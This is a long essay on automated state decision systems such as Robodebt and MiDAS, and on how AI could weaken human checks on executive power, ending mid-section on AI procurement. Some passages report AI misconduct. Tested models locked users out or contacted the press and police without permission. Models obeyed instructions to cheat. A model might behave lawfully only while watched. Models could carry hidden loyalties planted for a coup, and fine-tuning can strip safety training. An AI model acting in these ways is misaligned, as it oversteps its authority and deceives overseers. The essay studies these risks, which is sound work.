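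A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

The basic fault was in how the system calculated fortnightly income. Australian law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax data gave a total for a longer period, often the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the year's pay evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

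Suppose a casual warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. While out of work, the worker correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
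| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | No claim | A$50 |

The software calculates that the department overpaid the worker by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, although the worker owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. Averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

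The department had good reason to expect errors. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing, but a method that nearly always gives the wrong amount is a poor basis for demanding money.

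Recipients could in theory correct the figures, but the scheme went back about five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

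Some recipients did owe money, since people with irregular pay can easily misreport it. Averaging could also be legitimate if other evidence showed that someone's earnings were steady. The department had the legal power to get the real figures from employers, but that would have required staff, and the promised savings depended on not using them.

### Winning one debt at a time

People could appeal against a Robodebt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the claimant's debt from fortnightly pay records. The department's own lawyers found no grounds for appeal. The department corrected the cases it lost but kept averaging everybody else's income.

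According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the tribunal had rejected income averaging in 424 cases. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but he was citing the Royal Commission. The government eventually refunded about 381,000 people, roughly 900 for each such ruling.

Few people heard about the rulings because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that an appeal to the second level would have made the argument public. In 2018 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, dropped an appeal that would have exposed the question of whether the scheme was legal. Conceding single cases was a sensible strategy for departments that wanted to keep the scheme.

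Others attacked the scheme as a whole. In December 2016 and January 2017 the press published many stories about false debts, welfare groups complained to the minister, and a Senate committee made adverse findings. Ministers responded by citing an April 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The report accepted that the system's rules matched the legislation.

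Officials had misled the Ombudsman. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, and that Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including former prime minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because prosecutors could not have used their key admissions in a criminal court.

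Individual challenges to debts and political challenges to the policy were barely connected. Claimants who won favourable rulings could use them only against their own debts. Most critics of the policy had no access to those rulings, and the Ombudsman seems not to have known about them.

The scheme ended only after Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court. When Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady pay. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. It then settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaged data could not prove her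 debt.

A class action followed. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million and write off debts of A$1.751 billion, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain publicly when they automate decisions and let independent experts examine the rules. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level welfare rulings that raise significant legal points. Publishing these rulings would probably have helped most, because anyone fighting a Robodebt could have cited Carney's decision in April 2017. The Australian Government says it has accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but it rejected Holmes's separate proposal to reduce the secrecy of cabinet documents.

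### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the courts made things worse. The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents must cover part of the cost. For years, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove paying €500 of their share might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

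From 2013 the tax office also used a model that scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model learned from past cases, and for several years its inputs included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In some fraud investigations, officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, on the assumption that about 80% of them were guilty.

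There is no reliable overall error rate. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many had gone deep into debt.

Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament uncovered the facts. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. Parents had little to gain from appealing while the highest court upheld the rule, so the main pressure for change had to come from outside the appeals system.

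### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of fraud, which requires intent, rather than only to ask for money back. The state's unemployment agency was short of money after the 2008 recession and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud.

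The federal court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* describes how MiDAS handled a case. The system flagged the case, generated a questionnaire and reached a finding through logic trees, which are fixed sequences of "if this, then that" questions. It then produced a fraud notice and began collecting the money. A human could take over most of these steps but did not have to. Failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

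An earlier opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes how MiDAS also averaged a claimant's income over each week of a three-month period. Robodebt, which began later, involved the same mistake of averaging income.

By August 2015 MiDAS had flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the 93% covers findings that no human had reviewed. A fuller state review later put the error rate at 85% for findings the software made alone and 44% for those involving a person. Carr estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The state seized wages and tax refunds, and some of the accused lost their homes.

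The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, and lawsuits then forced the state to review old cases and pay people back. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims were also entitled to compensation for the wider damage, as Michigan Public (2022) reported, and the state settled for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). About 3,000 people share the money, roughly $6,700 each before legal fees, but most of the people MiDAS wrongly accused got no share.

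### What carries over to language models

These were simple programs, and none of them could read a letter from a claimant. Robodebt mostly did division, and MiDAS followed fixed rules. The Dutch model learned from data, but it produced only a score.

The most harmful decisions would be just as harmful with a better model. Officials chose to treat a failure to reply as proof, to go back years and to ignore adverse rulings. A language model given the same instructions could send the same demands in politer, more convincing letters.

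A language model reading case files would probably make different errors from Robodebt's. Robodebt repeated one mistake, so once the government admitted it, staff could search for debts calculated from averaged income and refund them. A language model may go wrong in a different way each time, and then no single search will find all the victims. But it could also read payslips, bank statements and emails from employers, so before anyone received a demand, it might do much of the checking that Human Services abandoned as too expensive.

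The best-documented cases involving language models in 2025 concern contracts and reports, not mass debts. Early that year, an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency used OpenAI models to find Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model was given only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model also generated false values for some contracts, listing ones worth as little as $35,000 at $34 million.

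The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as suitable for cancellation. Staff reviewed the list, but some had only hours to argue for keeping a contract. Veterans Affairs had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts by the time ProPublica published its article in June 2025, though not necessarily because of the model. The engineer said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output.

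Deloitte reviewed Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that can automatically suspend jobseekers' payments when they miss appointments. The consultancy's 2025 report cited publications that do not exist and included an invented quotation from Amato's court case. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and it refunded part of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations were sound.

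The framework itself had a more serious problem, unrelated to language models. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the government had cancelled 964 people's payments under it without properly applying a 2022 change in the law. With that change, Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the automated process continued as before.

### If the state punished every violation

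Parliament had been trying to restore enforcement discretion, officials' freedom not to pursue some violations of the law. Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove the need for this discretion across American government. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than prosecutors and agencies can enforce. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce, partly because agencies have to ration their resources.

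If software could detect every violation and prepare every case, a lack of resources would no longer justify leniency. The Constitution tells presidents to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A president could argue that this clause permits or even requires full enforcement.

Rozenshtein also worries that full enforcement would make punishment harsher than Congress intended. Legislators set heavy penalties on the assumption that most minor violations would go unpunished. On average, a violation costs the person who commits it:

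expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

With a 1% chance of detection, a $1,000 fine has an expected cost of $10. If detection becomes certain, the expected cost rises to $1,000 without any change in the law. To keep it at $10, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $10.

This calculation leaves out how people respond. Drivers who expect a fine every time will mostly slow down, so near-certain detection could even reduce total punishment. But deterrence works badly for rules that people break by accident, such as the Carer's Allowance earnings limit. Checking everyone also leads to many more false accusations, as happens when states run whole voter rolls through a citizenship check.

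Consistent enforcement may still be fairer than selective enforcement, and Rozenshtein accepts that equal protection law might favour a system that treats identical violations the same way. Human officials often use discretion unequally. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello studied speeding tickets in Florida, where highway patrol officers often lower the recorded speed to just below the point at which the fine jumps. They did this more often for white drivers than for Black and Hispanic drivers.

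Speed cameras do not let drivers off as a favour, but they have not removed inequality in ticketing. In 2022 ProPublica found that Chicago's traffic cameras ticketed households in mostly Black and Hispanic areas at about twice the rate of households in white areas. A government can apply the same rule at every camera and still burden some neighbourhoods more than others.

Legislatures can also lower penalties when detection improves. In New York City, a speed camera ticket costs $50 and adds no points to the driver's licence, a much lighter penalty than a typical ticket from a police officer. This was fairly easy to arrange because legislators had to authorise the cameras anyway and could set the fine at the same time. They are much less likely to revisit thousands of old statutes when an agency buys better software, and the old penalties apply until they do.

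A government can still choose whom to pursue, and practical limits also restrict enforcement. Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering the Department of Homeland Security to identify everyone who has overstayed a visa and send officers after them all. The department already counts suspected overstays and reported about 565,000 for the 2023 financial year. But officers have to find each person, and detention space and immigration judges are limited. Money is easier to take because the state can withhold a benefit or a tax refund. Full enforcement is therefore more plausible for debts and fines than for deportations.

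Letting officials choose which violations to punish could be more dangerous than punishing every violation. Full enforcement would also hurt the president's own supporters, who would probably complain. But if the state recorded every violation and punished only some, an official could look up a critic's record and find something to charge.

American law gives little help to defendants who claim selective prosecution. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that they must produce some evidence that the government did not prosecute similar people before they can demand its files. An agency that recorded every violation would have a list of the people it spared, but a defendant would need evidence from elsewhere before demanding that list.

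## AI systems in place of government officials

To use a record of every citizen's violations against critics, a president would still need an analyst to search it, a lawyer to draft the charges and an officer to make the arrest. Any of them could refuse, stall or call a journalist. If software did the analyst's and the lawyer's work, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate.

### Why rulers need cooperation

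On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, while staff and members of the public blocked their way. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, it credited this outcome partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

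Officials who refuse to carry out a government decision, or object to it, often fail to stop it. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left their jobs, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening. Australian officials kept Robodebt going for years after government lawyers had questioned it.

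Still, it is risky to give an unlawful order that many people must carry out. If each of *n* officials independently has a chance *p* of refusing or leaking, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of fifty officials independently had a 2% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one would refuse is 64%. Fifty copies of one AI model would probably all respond in much the same way, so the chance would stay close to 2%. The 64% figure is too high for real officials, who are not independent either, since they take cues from colleagues and one dismissal can deter a whole office from objecting. Uniformity could also protect the public, because if the model did refuse, every copy would refuse.

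### A model of the president

In his 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein described five ways AI could concentrate presidential power: near-permanent emergencies, full enforcement of the law, government propaganda on a huge scale, secret security systems that outsiders cannot understand, and much closer control of the executive branch. He thinks closer control would make the other four more powerful. It would work roughly like this:

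1. Engineers train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, so that it predicts what the president would want.
2. Agencies run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, which flags anything that conflicts with those predicted wishes.
3. The model also answers questions the president has never considered. Rozenshtein reckons that even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues. The model could judge a rule on wetland permits by what the president has said about energy.
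4. White House staff occasionally show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use the reaction to correct it.

All four steps are forecasts. Rozenshtein's closest example is an experiment by the Department of Government Efficiency in early 2025. In the lecture, he said the team had used Llama 2, a free model from Meta, to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them resignation terms. The team also used AI to assess whether the work employees reported each week was essential. Such software could also search the same messages for signs of disloyalty. But two months later Rozenshtein said he did not know how far the team had got, and called its work "a sort of shambles". The experiment was an attempt to monitor staff, and nobody had trained the model to imitate the president.

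Rozenshtein's technical forecasts were too cautious. He expected AI to manage large software projects and advanced mathematical proofs "by 2030 at the latest", and in December 2025 he said AI agents could work on their own for five to fifteen minutes. By late 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He had said that his argument depended only on existing tools or modest improvements, so faster progress removes one reason to doubt it, though it does much less to speed up government purchasing.

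### Errors, flattery and gaming

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. He brought up an American attack on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, in which a commander ordered a second strike that Donald Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have been happy with the second strike if it had caused no bad publicity, so a model would have had to predict the publicity too.

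Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to do better than the officials it replaces. He thinks it would add little to a decision like the strike, where the president's aides are already paying attention, but much more in parts of the government that the White House never looks at.

The president would also be least likely to notice mistakes in those parts. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong in the same way. If the president reviews ten random decisions a week, the chance of seeing even one of these errors in a year is about 5%. The aide who picks the sample could lower that chance further, and would also have a good deal of influence over what the model learns.

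Officials could also game the model. An official who wants a permit approved could reword the memo until the model accepts it, which is easier than persuading a sceptical boss.

Goldsmith also worried about losing the discussions between agencies, which sometimes bring up facts the president did not know. He suggested that a sensible president might prefer several models trained on trusted experts at lower levels. Rozenshtein agreed, and both thought this would still strengthen presidential control.

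In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) thinks a model that passes information up to the president would matter more than one that sends the president's views down. In his design, separate AI agents read the data of different departments and report to a single system in the Oval Office. If it worked, officials would lose much of the advantage over rulers that Weber thought they gained from their private knowledge. The president might also get better information, but DiNapoli warns that a model that tends to flatter its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

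Goldsmith doubted that the US government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein partly conceded this but thought some areas would be easy. For example, an agency could have a model score every asylum application, and the White House could make the scoring stricter or more generous. Each applicant might still be able to appeal individually but might never learn that someone had changed the scoring for everybody.

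### Refusals, leaks, speed and attribution

Rozenshtein returned to the subject with two other legal scholars in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026). They call AI systems that do officials' work "ExecAI". None of the three wants to keep AI out of government, and some would give it a large role, but they expect ExecAI to weaken four existing checks.

AI systems would probably refuse fewer unlawful orders than human officials do. The law protects civil servants who refuse to break it, and those who carry out an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. They may also refuse because they find an order repellent. Software has no career or conscience, and developers will build it to obey unless someone requires otherwise.

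If AI systems replaced government officials, fewer scandals would become public. Soldiers and officials who spoke up exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. A government will want AI systems that keep its secrets, so it may give them its most controversial work. However, software can keep a much fuller record than officials who talk in person, which would help expose wrongdoing if someone outside the agency can get the record.

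The government could also act before a court can stop it, as the IRS did when it gave taxpayers' addresses to ICE. Faster systems would leave more people to sue for damages afterwards, and it is difficult to sue the federal government for damages.

Finally, it may be harder to tell who did something. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of hacking a rival politician. An AI system could do this online without showing that it worked for the government.

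These arguments are about the future, and their authors accept that advanced AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. The human checks they want to preserve are also weaker than their examples suggest, as Robodebt and MiDAS showed. People sometimes refuse to comply, but a good system of government should not depend on that.

### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Past coups needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running. If AI systems could replace both, the plotters would need very few people to cooperate.

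"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into models that a government later installs in its army. Or a few people could get exclusive use of AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy.

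The argument depends on several conditions. AI must match or surpass human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, and it must be able to hold that power. Governments must let it replace people in important positions, especially in the armed forces. The systems must be loyal to the plotters, and the plotters' opponents must lack comparable systems that could stop them.

AI met some of these conditions better in late 2026 than when the three wrote, because it was more capable and the leading companies had unreleased models stronger than their public ones. But armies still consisted mostly of people, and even a president who controlled every memo in Washington would have needed soldiers to surround Congress. I therefore think the possibility of an AI-enabled coup is a reason to be careful with military AI, but it gives much weaker support to predictions about the civil service.

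The proposed safeguards are fairly modest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to train models that refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders check those models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to powerful systems, so that no single person controls them all.

### Who can be dismissed in 2026

The president's legal power over human officials grew in 2026. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses that power. Members of dozens of other commissions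 probably lost their protection too.

The Court made an exception for the central bank. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that in a separate case the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in her job while her lawsuit continues.

*Slaughter* concerned the heads of an agency, while AI is more likely to replace the people who work for them. Trump had already, on 3 June, moved about 8,000 career employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a new class of posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will.

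The 8,000 people make up about 0.3% of the federal workforce, fewer than the 50,000 the government first estimated, but almost all are in senior grades. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the law professor Nicholas Bednar (2026) found that the list covers 137 positions at the White House budget office, which has 518 employees. He suspects the government started with a small group to help it win the lawsuits against the policy and will add more people later. The list also includes attorneys who determine whether an agency's actions are legal, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*. Those attorneys are well placed to object to an unlawful order.

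Most civil servants still have legal protection, though the government is testing it. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, by an email that cited the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. She says she was dismissed because her father, the former FBI director James Comey, is an old opponent of Trump. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that her dismissal broke civil service law and that Article II did not override that law. He awarded her back pay up to December 2025, when she seems to have taken another job.

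The government plans to appeal, according to *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (The Dispute Index, 2026). Other courts are considering the same question. In June, a federal appeals court agreed to have all its judges hear a challenge to "Article II" firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In early December, a judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge to proceed with another such challenge (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

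Comey's win came fifteen months after she lost her job. An official thinking about refusing an order would have to weigh that delay, even if the law supported them. If the government could also hand the official's work to software, it would lose less by firing them.

### The case for obedience

There is a strong democratic case for giving the president more control over officials. Voters elect the president but not civil servants, so an official who quietly stalls a lawful policy is overriding the voters' choice. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* describes the power to remove policy officials as "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". Chief Justice Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that officials whom the president can remove stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy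 Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

Central control can also make it easier to know whom to blame. Caputo thinks *Slaughter* does this by concentrating responsibility in the president, although he believes the Court is sacrificing too much expertise. Bureaucratic delay also does not mainly protect the weak. For example, a person waiting for a disability payment gains nothing from an office that ignores instructions to work faster.

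Goldsmith asked why anyone should call the arrangement a dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine a president they detest holding the same power. He also thinks a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may reflect the public will better than one person's wishes do.

I find Rozenshtein's answer mostly persuasive, because a presidential election is a very imprecise way to control millions of decisions. Voters cannot punish a president for the model's output on wetland permits if they never hear about it. The president is also supposed to carry out the laws Congress passed. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of turning that duty into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

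The same job protection covers an official who refuses to break the law and one who stalls lawful work because they voted for the other side. It would be better to keep only the first kind of resistance. Supporters of law-following AI think software could refuse illegal orders while carrying out lawful ones without political resistance.

### How a model would judge an order

Law-following AI systems are designed to refuse to break the law, even when their user orders them to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for AI agents in general, because people use computers to commit crimes and will use agents for the same purpose. For government, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for verifying that agents obey the law before they get any official power.

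An AI system could judge some orders fairly easily. Suppose ICE asks an AI system at the IRS for a million addresses. The system looks up Section 6103 of the tax code, finds that most of the requests lack the address information the section requires, and refuses those requests. Such a system could have prevented most of the IRS's violations.

The new SAVE system would be harder, because it depended partly on whether checking voters is "compatible" with the reason for collecting Social Security records. A model could only estimate how a court would rule, and then it would need a rule for when to refuse. Let *p* be the probability that an order is unlawful, *H* the harm from carrying out an unlawful order and *D* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing causes less expected harm when:

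*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If wrongly carrying out the order would be nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the model should refuse whenever the chance that the order is illegal is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should refuse only when that chance is above 50%. Someone has to decide how bad each mistake is, and a government would presumably decide differently than a civil liberties group would.

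### Whose interpretation counts

An executive order from February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. A model that followed the same rule would approve anything the attorney general approved. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar problem with the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch and could write biased opinions to permit harmful uses of AI.

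If the model instead predicted what judges would decide, it could overrule the attorney general on an unsettled question, which would be hard to justify. A workable compromise might be for the model to refuse only orders that contradict a court ruling or the plain words of a statute. It could carry out other orders and record any doubts about their legality where a court or inspector could read them. This would stop fewer abuses, but it would leave contested questions to people with the authority to settle them.

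An AI system that always obeys the law does not protect people from bad laws. After Congress suspended census confidentiality in 1942, such a system at the Census Bureau would probably have handed over the names of Japanese Americans without objection.

The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a meeting of more than forty scholars without trying to report a consensus. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the legal side is easier, since Spanish law already has entities with legal duties but no legal personality. She worries more that a model could behave lawfully during tests and differently when checks weaken.

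### Whether a government could retrain it

A government that has its own copy of a model can change it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A supplier can restrict such a service, but it has no control over a model that anyone can download, such as the Llama model in the 2025 email experiment.

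Retraining a model is also easier to hide than replacing people. The press would report it if a president dismissed every lawyer in a department, but an engineer could change the model overnight without the public noticing. Law-following AI could restrain a government only if someone outside the executive tested the version that agencies use and retested it after each update.

Congress could require this as a condition of buying AI. It is unclear whether courts would uphold such a law after *Slaughter*, because the government could argue that it interferes with the president's control of the executive branch. There is some reason to think they would, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Passing the law looks harder than defending it in court, because a president could veto the bill.

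### What models do when told to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, supports the fear that software will refuse less often than people. Participants in an experiment earned more money when they reported higher die rolls, and some wrote instructions for a human or a language model to report the rolls for them. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models were far more likely than the humans to obey. Explicitly banning cheating at the task made the models obey less often, but usually did not stop them completely.

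The study tested cheating at dice for small sums, which is much less serious than an unlawful arrest, and companies train their models much harder against serious crimes. Its models were also out of date by late 2026. The study is still useful because it compared people and machines on the same task, which most tests of AI safety do not.

In other tests, models resisted too readily. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4, when tested on made-up cases of serious wrongdoing, often locked users out of their systems or emailed the press and the police. It did so when it had suitable tools and instructions to act boldly. That October, the company described tests in which models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a firm putting sugar in sweets. A model that cannot distinguish harmless conduct from fraud should not decide which government secrets to leak.

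Anthropic has since told its models to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, which is a reasonable response to those results. At least for now, its models will therefore not call journalists as some officials used to.

### Company rules against seizing power

Some developers have written their own rules against AI helping people take power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, tells the company's models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as soldiers might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, a model should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. The document covers Anthropic's general models, but the company also has specialised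 models that do not fully fit it.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also rules out using the company's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic life.

These rules give a private company some power over elected governments. Nobody voted for Anthropic's definition of legitimacy, and a model could wrongly judge a lawful but unpopular policy to be illegitimate. If a president declared an emergency that courts had not yet reviewed, the model's refusal to help could amount to a company ruling on a constitutional dispute. The company might also be tempted to make exceptions for itself.

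The usual defence of a company that refuses a government request is that companies need not sell a service for every purpose, just as a printing firm can turn down a job. This defence works if the government can easily switch to another supplier, but it is less convincing if agencies have built their daily work around one company's model, because a refusal could then stop work unrelated to the dispute.

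I think such a veto is easiest to justify when the rule is public, applies to the company's own leaders and covers only flagrant cases, such as cancelling an election or defying a final court order. Broader restrictions on what a government may do should come from a legislature. Until the legislature acts, a government that dislikes a company's rule can look for another supplier or demand a contract that overrides it.

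## AI suppliers, government buyers and the terms of their contracts

A government can switch suppliers only if it can afford to leave its current one, and it can dictate contract terms only if the supplier badly wants the sale. Most governments rent the AI models they use, often through an online service that the supplier can change or retire.

### How a buyer gets stuck

A buyer is locked in when leaving a supplier would be more expensive or disruptive than it can accept. The New York Police Department faced this problem in 2017, when it tried to replace its Palantir software. BuzzFeed News reported that the police asked for a copy of the analysis they had produced in the system and a key to translate it into their new software's format. Palantir supplied a file but not the key, saying the key would expose its intellectual property. The police still had their arrest records, but they could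 not easily transfer the connections that detectives had drawn between them.

A locked-in buyer also tends to pay more. Suppose an agency pays its supplier *P* a year, a rival would charge *Q*, and switching would cost *S* once. Over *n* years, staying is cheaper as long as:

*n*(*P* − *Q*) < *S*

If switching suppliers would cost an agency $30 million and the agency plans five years ahead, its current supplier can charge almost $6 million a year more than a rival and still keep the contract.

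This gives suppliers a good reason to start with low prices. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US agencies for $1 for the first year. FedScoop reported that by the following summer, millions of federal employees were using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under deals that were about to expire. In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the buying for civilian agencies, expanded its Anthropic agreement. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase, which leaves agencies paying 60% of the normal price, far more than the initial $1.

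Chatbots are fairly easy to swap, since three companies sell similar ones. An AI agent that reads an agency's case files and updates its payment system is much harder to replace. Staff also get used to how one model behaves and write their instructions to suit it.

Suppliers also decide when to retire a model. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Sonnet model on 30 November. An agency using that version had 61 days to test a replacement.

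Some people conclude that the state is becoming dependent on a few companies, which could bargain over policy as well as price. A quarrel in June 2025 gave some idea of what this might look like. Donald Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. NASA had no other American vehicle ready to carry its crews, and an agency that runs on a single company's AI platform would be in a similar position.

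### What the state can do to its suppliers

The state can push back in ways that ordinary customers can't. It can stop buying, although this may not hurt suppliers much. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, notes that federal contracts bring in only a small fraction of the leading AI companies' commercial revenue (Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*).

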